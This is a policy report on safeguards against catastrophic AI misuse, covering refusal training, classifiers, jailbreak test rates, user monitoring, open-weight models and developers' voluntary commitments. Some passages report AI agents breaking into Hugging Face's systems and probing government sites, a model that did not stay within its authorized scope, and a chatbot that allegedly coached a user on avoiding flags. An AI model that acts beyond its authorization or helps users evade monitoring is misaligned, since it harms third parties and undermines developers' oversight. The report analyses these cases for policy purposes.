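A good score in a cyber test is closer to a real attack than a good score in a virology test, as the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face showed. Disclosures about models' behavior in cyber evaluations also led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from a model acting against its developers' intentions from "very low" to "low". Researchers who assume that harm requires a malicious human will miss incidents like the Hugging Face break-in.

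### The lag

Policymakers rarely get evidence that is both quick and rigorous, because the models in a careful study are old by the time it is published. METR notes that four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. Hong and colleagues published six months after the trial ended, and at the end of 2026 their results describe models that are about a year and a half old. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports a similar delay in medicine. The model was 21 months old in the median randomized trial, compared with three months in the median preprint, a paper that researchers post before peer review.

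More trials would help. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, very little next to the cost of training a frontier model, and METR suggests running one perhaps twice a year. Skilled staff are scarcer than money, and setting up the first trial took four people more than a year. The British government is putting £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. This makes the lab awkwardly dependent on the companies whose models it will study. Voluntary cooperation can still yield good evidence. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, was one of the laboratory trial's two funders, and nobody dictated the result.

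### Act before proof, or wait for it

People who favor waiting to regulate can point to how inaccurate the expert forecasts were. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's outcome before they knew it. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, forecast 16%. A government that had written its rules on the advice of virologists in 2025 would have regulated a danger that the best available trial did not then find. Burdensome rules also do harm, for example when a filter blocks a biologist's vaccine research, and they are hard to repeal once agencies and companies have organized their work around them.

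The case for acting before there is proof starts from the fact that no one can recall a released pathogen, whereas developers can remove an unnecessary filter in an afternoon. Sella Nevo of RAND argues that nobody knows how fast these capabilities will advance or who will exploit them first, but that there is still time to build preventive measures. Waiting for proof also means waiting for a trial whose results will describe last year's models, and an attack could provide the proof first.

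Surveys by Parry and colleagues put rough numbers on the disagreement. The researchers also asked about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, deliberate or accidental, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Among those who answered both surveys, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the trial's result. They were then asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. They put the risk at 0.7% in that case, compared with 0.3% if only 5% of the AI group succeeded. By their estimates, the fivefold uplift would add 0.4 percentage points to the risk.

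The invented safeguard from the economic example costs $300 million a year and halves the risk of a $1 trillion loss. Halving an extra 0.4% risk would save an expected $2 billion a year, so the safeguard would be worth buying even if there were only a 15% chance that current models add that much risk. But if five developers each had to pay $300 million to achieve the same reduction, the chance would have to be at least 75%. The forecasters' median prediction was that only 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026. All of these are guesses about rare events, and they vary widely. A quarter of the original respondents put the outbreak risk at 1% or more, while another quarter put it at 0.005% or less, so a sensible person could conclude either that the safeguard is worth its cost or that it isn't.

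The dispute is easier to resolve if the decision can be undone. METR argues that a few months of extra risk may be tolerable for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, as long as misuse is unlikely, because the developer can tighten its safeguards if a trial has a worrying result. This does not work for an open-weight model, which nobody can take back, or if the possible harm in the meantime is too great. METR also distinguishes building a safeguard from having to use it reliably. Filters take months to develop, so a company that waits for a worrying result before starting will be late. Starting early also lets the company learn which harmless questions its filter blocks by mistake.

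A legislator who accepts that reasoning could require developers to have safeguards ready now, and could set in advance the trial result that would oblige them to switch the safeguards on. The legislator would still have to decide how large an effect would trigger that duty. METR gives a gap of 15 percentage points between the groups as an example of a result that would change the assessment, but a trial as small as the first could easily miss a smaller gap that still mattered.

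## Tests of safeguards and of user monitoring

Requiring developers to have safeguards ready is worthwhile only if the safeguards work. Developers build them in layers, so a request that gets past one may still be blocked by the next. Most of the published measurements of how well they work come from the developers.

### Refusals and filters

The first layer is the model's own training to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how the model handled biology requests, leaving out the effect of other safeguards. Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe requests, compared with 94.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes unsafe answers almost 30 times rarer. It also refused 2.2% of harmless requests, twice Sol's 1.1%. That looks like a good trade for pathogens, although the wrongful refusals mostly affect biologists.

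People seeking dangerous help can disguise their requests to get around a refusal, which is called jailbreaking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got through, so developers add a second layer of safeguards.

This layer is a classifier, which filters requests and answers. Anthropic's first public design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier to screen requests and another to screen answers as the model wrote them. The design required 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of queries in real traffic.

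*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's replacement, which uses much less computation. A "probe" first checks every conversation with a simple calculation on numbers that the model has already produced internally. In one example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations for each word or piece of a word, while a small separate model needs about 8 billion. If the probe's score is high, a separate model checks the request and the answer together. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of it to that model, and the whole system flagged only 0.05% of queries for refusal.

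The new system used 3.5% as much computing power as its predecessor. If the predecessor added 23% to the computing power needed to run the model, the new system adds less than 1%.

Anthropic also had people spend an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system, looking for a single method that would draw detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In about 198,000 attempts, nobody found a method that worked on all eight, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. One method worked on more than five. At the older system's failure rate, the testers would have been expected to find three or four such methods. Finding only one is encouraging, but if the new system were no better, there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Skilled testers outside the main programme had also broken an intermediate version.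 Government testers have found weaknesses in developers' safeguards too, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* quotes a minister on working with developers to fix them before wide release.

Two layers protect much better than one only if they fail on different requests. Of the cyber jailbreaks, 8.5% got past Astra. If a classifier missed 10% of jailbreaks and its errors were independent of Astra's, fewer than 1% of the cyber jailbreaks would get past both layers. If it made the same errors as Astra, the full 8.5% would. OpenAI trains its refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a separate model were more independent than those of two separate models. A law that only required a certain number of layers would not ensure that they fail on different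 requests.

### What the refusal rates leave out

A refusal rate of 0.05% is an average over all traffic, most of which is unrelated to weapons. If one query in 100 concerned biology and all the refusals were among those queries, the refusal rate for biology queries would be 5%.

Refusal rates are much higher on harmless requests that researchers choose as a test. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026) reports that an unprotected model refused 8% of 100 such prompts. Adding a separate guard model raised the share left unanswered to 26%, and adding an instruction that primed the model to refuse raised it to 39%. These figures are compatible with Anthropic's because the systems and the requests were different. A refusal rate therefore means little unless the developer also explains which requests it counted.

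Developers can reduce this burden. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic claims its classifiers trigger 85% less often on that model than before. On one benchmark, the trigger rate fell from 42% to 5%. Anthropic had a commercial reason to make this change, since the earlier filters gave customers reason to complain.

These improvements support letting developers design their own safeguards. A statute written in early 2025 that required Anthropic's original two classifiers would have locked in a more expensive system that refused more customers. The improvements are weaker support for letting developers also set the standard, because a law could set a test that any design may pass, provided it specified the harmful requests a system must stop and the harmless ones it must answer. The low cost of safeguards supports both sides. Requiring a safeguard that adds 1% to computing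 costs would burden developers little, but they also have little reason to skip it even if a rival does.

Outside evaluators would struggle to run such a test without the developer's help. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks used 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip. Its testers could also read the model's private reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies. An auditor with an ordinary account and a small budget would probably find less and might pass a weak system, so a law requiring audits would also need to require access.

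### From the request to the person

An attacker can try more than once. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If the developer closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5%. This is the main reason to monitor an account's activity over time as well as each request.

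Some patterns of misuse also can't be detected from any single message. OpenAI warns that a user can combine individually permissible steps into something harmful across several sessions, accounts and products. For accounts it considers higher risk, the company makes the model refuse a wider range of requests and gives its monitoring systems more of the user's history. It is less concerned about a single harmful answer in biology, because it expects an attacker to need repeated help with his specific problems.

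Developers need records to review patterns of use, and some customers pay for services that don't keep them. A related OpenAI system, which monitors for models that exceed their instructions, has a similar limitation. Some requests from software developers arrive without an identifier that would link them, so the system checks each one but cannot connect them into a longer sequence. A law that required AI developers to detect patterns would in effect require them to keep more of their customers' data.

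Staff who review flagged conversations have to decide whether a user is writing a thriller, indulging a fantasy or planning a crime. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, describes that decision in CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) and expects any system for flagging users to make mistakes. He points to automatic reporting of child abuse images, which caught parents who had photographed their child in the bath, and to no-fly lists that innocent people struggled to get off. CityNews interviewed him after the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting in Canada, when the government was pressing OpenAI to report more users.

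The last layer is an identity check for customers who want restricted capabilities. Anthropic sells the same model as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI has separate access programmes for security researchers and life-science organisations, and it keeps monitoring the customers it admits.

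In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit with its ordinary safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue, the access level for defenders. On simulated attacks like those companies commission against their own networks, its completion rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. The ordinary safeguards do block dangerous work, but they also block defenders who have not yet passed the check. An attacker who takes over a vetted customer's account gets that customer's access, and OpenAI lists this among the threats it plans for.

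### The base-rate problem

User monitoring is also difficult because so few users are planning an attack that even an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent people. In an invented example, an AI service has 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom 120 are planning an attack. Its detector catches 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore flags about 119 plotters and 1.2 million other people, so only about one in 10,000 flagged users is a plotter.

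No real detector is likely to be this good. The 0.05% in Anthropic's trial is a share of queries, and people send many queries. If refusals were spread evenly across queries, about 5% of people who sent 100 queries a week would have at least one refused each week, which is 50 times the hypothetical detector's error rate. The 99% is even harder to check, because nobody has a large sample of real plotters to test on. OpenAI tests its misuse monitor on synthetic examples, borderline cases from real traffic, and conversations its investigators found.

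The number of plotters may also be too high. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) takes its counts from POICN, a database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots. The database has 89 biological plots with an apparent intent to release an agent, 23 of which led to its use. It also has 387 such chemical plots, of which 214 led to use and 11 caused 100 or more casualties. The database includes only discovered plots, but these counts suggest that 120 active plotters in one week is high for a detector that looks only for such weapons. If there were 12 plotters instead, one flag in 100,000 would be correct.

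More review considerably improves the odds that a flagged account belongs to a plotter. Suppose a slower, more thorough program checks the full history of every flagged account, keeping 90% of the plotters flagged and clearing 99% of the innocent users. Human reviewers then check the accounts still flagged, with the same success rates.

| After this stage | Plotters still flagged | Others still flagged | Flags that are right |
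|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 119 | 1,200,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Automated account review | 107 | 12,000 | 1 in 113 |
| Human review | 96 | 120 | 4 in 9 |

After three stages, almost half the flags are correct. At half an hour per account, the human stage takes about 6,000 hours a week, the work of 150 full-time reviewers. If people had to review all 1.2 million of the detector's flags, the company would need 5,000 reviewers even at ten minutes per flag. Most of the reduction in reviewers' work therefore comes from the automated middle stage.

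The extra stages also miss 23 of the plotters the detector had caught, and they expose innocent people's private conversations to closer reading. Strangers read about 12,000 of these conversations a week. If the detector's mistakes fell on different people each week, it would flag about 62 million innocent people in a year, roughly one user in 20.

The calculation also assumes that each stage's errors are independent of the others'. In practice, if the detector flags a crime novelist's questions, the second program probably will too. If that program cleared only 90% of innocent users, the company would need about 1,500 human reviewers, and only one in 13 or 14 of the flags left at the end would be correct.

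How much false flags matter depends on what a flag leads to. If 10,000 innocent users are flagged for each plotter, and each loses two minutes to a blocked answer, interrupting one plotter takes about 330 hours of other people's time. That is worthwhile if he might have killed dozens. If each flag instead sends the police to someone's door, 10,000 visits to innocent people for each plotter would be intolerable. A law could therefore require automatic blocking on fairly weak evidence, but require much stronger evidence and a human decision before a company reports anyone. A single standard for both would produce either too little blocking or far too many reports.

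### Models that nobody can monitor

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that none of these layers is dependable for an open-weight model. Some of these models have few safeguards to remove. In tests by the British and American governments, the safeguards of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not block offensive cyber work, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

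Opponents of compulsory safeguards can therefore argue that a rule for closed models inconveniences millions of honest customers, while a determined attacker can download an open-weight model instead. This argument is weaker the further open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute, put the average lag since January at four months on its index of general capability. In July AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months for cyber skills alone, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI based its estimate on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated a lag of six to seven months for cyber skills.

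The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber than the strongest closed American models. None of these estimates measures biology separately, and AISI cautions against extending its cyber results to other fields.

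One reply to the objection is that a lag gives defenders time. If AISI's range held for Astra, which came out in September 2026, an open-weight model would match its cyber skills between January and April 2027. Defenders with early access could use those months to find and repair flaws before attackers had an equally capable model without Astra's safeguards. This works better for software than for disease, because a company can repair a program in days or weeks, whereas developing a new vaccine and vaccinating a population takes much longer. Even with software, hospitals and water utilities are often slow to update their systems. AISI also says its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

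A government could also require tests of any sufficiently capable model before its developer publishes the parameters. The tests would have to use a version with its refusals removed, since that is the version an attacker would use. If the model failed, the developer could keep it behind its own filters or train it again without the dangerous material. The case for requiring tests is stronger for these models than for closed ones, because a developer that finds a problem after publication can do nothing about it.

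The difficulty is jurisdiction, because the leading open-weight models in the British and American tests come from Chinese companies, which an American law could not stop from publishing. The law could stop an American company, but that company's customers might then switch to an untested Chinese model. Current voluntary arrangements do not solve this problem either. The White House's framework for reviewing closed models' cyber risks reportedly leaves out open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

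Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both could be right, since Hugging Face has expert staff that most hospitals lack.

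Attackers who download a model without safeguards still face other obstacles. They need materials, equipment and practical skill, and sellers of synthetic DNA can screen their orders. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which the law could require to filter and monitor use. The price of running these models will not deter attackers. AISI estimates that a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 to run on Anthropic's Claude Opus models and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model.

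Monitoring closed models will still catch some people, because not every plotter is careful enough to switch to open-weight models. But it becomes less worthwhile as more of them do. If half of the 120 hypothetical plotters switched, the three stages of review would find about 48 instead of 96, while the company would still have to check the same 1.2 million innocent people every week.

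## Whether developers kept their voluntary commitments

Developers built most of the safeguards described so far without a law that required them. But they had made promises to governments, first at the White House in 2023 and then around a summit in Seoul in 2024, and enough time has passed to check whether they kept them.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more signed that September, and Apple became the 16th in July 2024. xAI did not sign. The companies promised to test their models for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, to share information about dangers with governments and each other, and to protect the models' trained parameters, or weights, from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who found flaws, mark AI-generated images and audio,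 report publicly on their models, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

In *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the Biden administration described these promises as one step and said an executive order and bipartisan legislation would follow. President Trump later rescinded the order, and Congress has not passed the legislation, so only the voluntary commitments remain. They included no penalties and no way to monitor whether companies complied. The first version applied only to models more powerful than any already released, which excluded GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

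The Seoul commitments bear more directly on mass-casualty events. Sixteen companies, this time including xAI, agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, keep their models below them, and potentially halt development if they could not. In effect, each promised to write a safety framework and follow it. Williams and Freund count 12 companies with such frameworks by early 2026 in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI. If that count is complete, at least four of the Seoul signatories had not published one.

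The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36*, written just after the Seoul summit, called frameworks of this kind useful but insufficient, because companies could violate them "without serious repercussions". A reader with experience of voluntary commitments in other industries replied that this was too simple, because a company that abandons a promise looks untrustworthy to its staff and to regulators. It may also face lawsuits for deception if it advertised the safety practice or described it to shareholders. Large organizations also find it hard to dismantle established teams and procedures. These are real deterrents, but most of them depend on someone outside the company noticing that it broke its promise.

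### What outsiders could find

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed 16 companies against the eight White House commitments, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. Two of them separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest.

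The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Meta and Amazon (67% each). Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six highest scorers were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, so the developers most likely to build a dangerous model had the best records. This gives some support to the case for self-regulation.

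The overall scores are a poor guide to safety, though, because they give an indicator about watermarks the same weight as one about weapons. Companies averaged 92% on marking images and sound, in many cases only because they made no models that produce either. They averaged 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the company scores it reports fit the lower figure.) Some of those zeros matter little, since several of the companies mostly don't develop models, but the individual indicators are still more informative than the overall scores.

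| What the companies had promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Join a body that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Test for all the risks listed in the commitment | 2 |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 |

Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had tested for the full list of risks, and only they had agreements giving the government's AI safety institute access to their models.

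The main limit of the study is that an action the company did not disclose scores zero. OpenAI got no point for a program to detect insider threats, but it may well have had one and not disclosed it, since describing defenses can help a thief. The companies had promised to publish what they did only under the commitment on public reporting. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each of the indicators on weight security, so some disclosure must be possible. They also scored some actions generously. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The 53% measures what the companies documented, so it could be too low or too high as a measure of what they did.

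The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed companies' behavior, because a company that would have tested its models anyway gets the same score as one that started testing because it had promised to. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. The researchers suspect that the commitments were already a better fit for the early signatories' ordinary business.

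These findings describe practice two years ago, before most of the models discussed in this report existed. The most relevant finding today is that, 17 months after the first companies signed, careful researchers with hundreds of documents could not tell whether companies had kept their promises in about half of the cases. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilment, and that companies publish a progress report, perhaps six months after signing.

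### A pledge revised, not broken

The easiest way for a developer to escape a promise is to change it, and a scorecard misses that too. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, pledging not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic withdrew the pledge in February 2026.

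Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains why the company dropped its pledge to pause. It argues that the total risk depends on every developer, so if Anthropic paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that promises by one company alone made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic is describing the racing problem from the economic models. However, it gave up the pledge in anticipation of a situation that it conceded had not yet arisen.

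Williams and Freund report a second reason, less familiar and probably better. The old policy required very expensive safeguards or a pause once a model crossed a danger threshold, so the company had an incentive not to conclude that one had. Any law whose duties begin when a developer declares its own model dangerous would have the same problem. Having an independent evaluator make that judgment would remove much of the incentive.

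Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It still promises to maintain its protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do, including filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. But it moved stronger measures, such as security that could stop a foreign state from stealing model weights, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. In exchange, it promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, set safety goals and grade itself against them, and make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguards if the cost was comparable.

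The new version also dropped the old policy's references to cyber operations. Anthropic did not explain the change, and Williams and Freund guess that it had come to think cyber risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Within months, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

How much Anthropic gave up depends on how binding the old pledge was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the revision, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He admits that it was easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". According to Williams and Freund, the first version allowed weaker safeguards only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a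 global catastrophe, while the second allowed them whenever a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Both exceptions were public, but many people understood the pledge as Sarah Myers West describes it in the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, as a promise to stop building its tools if it could not make them safe. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting that impression.

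They disliked the revision at first but came to view it more favorably, mostly because they thought an honest policy was better than a promise the company would not have kept. They think that without the revision, Anthropic would have had to either pause and fall behind, or invoke the exception and argue that the added risk was small even when it wasn't. They still see a loss, because a pause would have hurt a leading developer and so been a believable warning, which might have pushed governments to act. A report that finds the risk unacceptable would not have the same effect if the company released the model anyway. They also worry that other companies, many of which modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will weaken those frameworks without adding the new reports.

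Under the old policy, Anthropic committed to strong future safeguards and could lower them if its rivals fell short. Under the new one, it commits to weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. This creates a further problem, because two companies that both followed the new policy could each wait indefinitely for the other to act, whereas both would keep strong safeguards under the old one.

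California's SB 53 would not prevent a revision like this, because it leaves the content of the framework to the developer. Anthropic had gone furthest in trying to do without compulsion, but it argues for compulsion stronger than SB 53 to implement the industry-wide recommendations. It writes that the best way to implement them is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which arguments for safety are adequate. In March, Williams and Freund thought Anthropic's lobbying fell short of this position, but the draft bill it has since shared with Congress partly addresses their complaint.

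### What made developers stop

Developers have also taken expensive precautions voluntarily. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their precautions against biological misuse in 2025, when no American law required it and no attack had happened. Anthropic's costly first classifiers were among these precautions, and the company credits its policy with being a "forcing function" for work of this kind. This is the best evidence that a voluntary framework can change what a company does. A law that required proof of danger first would have taken effect later, or not at all, given the result of the laboratory trial.

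The companies gave up more in the summer of 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI again paused training of its latest models and promised to resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests,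 WSJ reports* (2026).

These decisions don't fit a simple race in which skipping safety is always to a developer's advantage. Anthropic paused some of its work six months after withdrawing its pledge to pause, so the written promise was apparently not the main reason. The obvious pressure on both companies was public knowledge that their agents had broken into other organizations' systems, which gave them reason to fear lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. A developer whose agents escape its controls also has a problem with its own product, even if it doesn't care about harm to others.

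OpenAI's decision to shelve the release is the hardest of these to attribute to outside pressure, because the company acted on its own tests before customers had the model. But the decision followed a summer of bad publicity about the same kind of behavior.

All four decisions concerned models that acted outside their instructions. They are weaker evidence of what a developer would do if its models followed instructions but were unusually helpful to poisoners, since there might be no smaller, embarrassing incident to prompt a pause before the first attack. The companies also decided for themselves when to resume. OpenAI has since published a system card for GPT-6.2.

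### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies made new promises in the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its four layers run from internal controls to a board committee that receives the auditor's reports. The controls must cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must keep models from hacking into systems, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The four layers mostly involve monitoring models and do not specify how closely a company should monitor its users.

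Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House's AI Responsibility Accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Both companies had signed voluntary commitments in 2023. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open whether governments should later turn its steps into law, but commits the companies to them either way. In June, Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government would examine frontier models before release. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring interprets the accord as a turn towards lighter regulation.

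On paper, the accord improves on the 2023 commitments, which had no auditor. It falls short of what Wang and colleagues recommended because it does not define how well a control must work and applies the same terms to Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as to OpenAI. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish them, so a future scorer could probably confirm that each company had hired an auditor but not learn what the auditor found.

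Each company will choose and pay the firm that audits it, which makes the quality of the auditors a separate problem. A commercial auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the accord needs rules for auditors too, partly to protect those who do the work properly from "being undercut by those who don't". An auditor who spends months trying to break a company's filters must charge more than one who only checks that the filters exist, and may report worse results. Without a common standard, a company that wants a quick certificate can hire the less thorough auditor.

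Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force that Trump set up in October to coordinate AI policy. After its first meeting, Clayton said the task force had set out a "protocol and path" for implementing the accord, according to *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), from the conservative site RedState. He has since called the government "the cop on the beat", and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the task force is considering compulsory incident reports. Representative Lori Trahan objects that the initiative has no durable strategy backed by Congress, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

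The White House announced the first deadlines on 3 December, when officials met all six signatories, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire their external auditors and announce a process for putting controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have their board committees meet to review compliance.

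Two months after the signing, the companies had agreed on a timetable, which is more than the White House obtained in 2023. The order of the dates is odd, though. The companies must hire auditors a month before the standards for the audits are due, and the board committees may review compliance on the day the standards are due. The first reviews can therefore cover little more than whether the required measures exist.

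The task force has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should have in regulating AI. That period ends on 1 February if counted from the task force's creation on 4 October, one day after the deadline for the board meetings. Clayton will therefore have to advise on whether self-regulation is enough before the accord has produced much evidence.

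## Cases in which a developer decided whether to tell the authorities

The companies' promises to governments covered testing, security and audits, but each developer still decided when to tell the police about a dangerous user. In June 2025, OpenAI decided whether to tell the police about a ChatGPT user who, eight months later, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia.

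### Tumbler Ridge

Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, and OpenAI's automated review flagged her messages. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported that employees were alarmed and debated whether to alert the police, according to Global News' *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*. OpenAI gives such cases to a small team of trained reviewers. It tells the police if they find "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. The company decided that Van Rootselaar's messages did not meet this standard. It banned her account in June 2025 and did not contact the police.

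On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. News reports put the number of wounded at 25 or 27, for a total of at most 35 victims. This is below the threshold in California's SB 53, which would not have covered a shooting by a person in any case.

The day after the attack, OpenAI officials met a representative of the British Columbia government to discuss opening an office in Canada. The two sides had arranged the meeting weeks before. The province says the officials did not mention that the company might have evidence about the shooting. On 12 February OpenAI asked the province how to reach the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

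OpenAI later acknowledged that Van Rootselaar had used a second account after the ban. Reports of what happened on it remain allegations. The magazine *Mother Jones* reported in September that OpenAI had banned the first account over talk of attacking a well-known shopping mall, and that on the second account ChatGPT advised her on how to avoid another flag. In November it reported that the chatbot had praised a weapon accessory she had made and helped her with it, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026). If these reports are accurate, OpenAI's safeguards failed as well as its judgment about whether to tell the police, and a duty to report users does not stop a model from encouraging them.

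Eight deaths in the attack and a minister's threat of government action prompted OpenAI to revise its voluntary standard within weeks. In February Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned the company's executives to Ottawa and said afterwards that they had offered no substantial new safety measures. Justice Minister Sean Fraser warned that the government would make changes if OpenAI did not. By April OpenAI said it had improved how it assesses and escalates threats and how it detects people who come back after a ban. Altman also apologized that month for the failure to alert the police. According to a statement from Solomon's office in Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, OpenAI has since set up direct contact with the RCMP's cybercrime centre and reviewed past cases. The office called it "premature" to judge these steps sufficient.

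### The lawsuits and the records

*OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reports that families of the victims filed seven lawsuits in a federal court in California, and that school staff and students filed 30 more in September. British Columbia sued later that month, and the local school district has also sued. David Eby, the premier at the time, blamed OpenAI for the 30 new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation.

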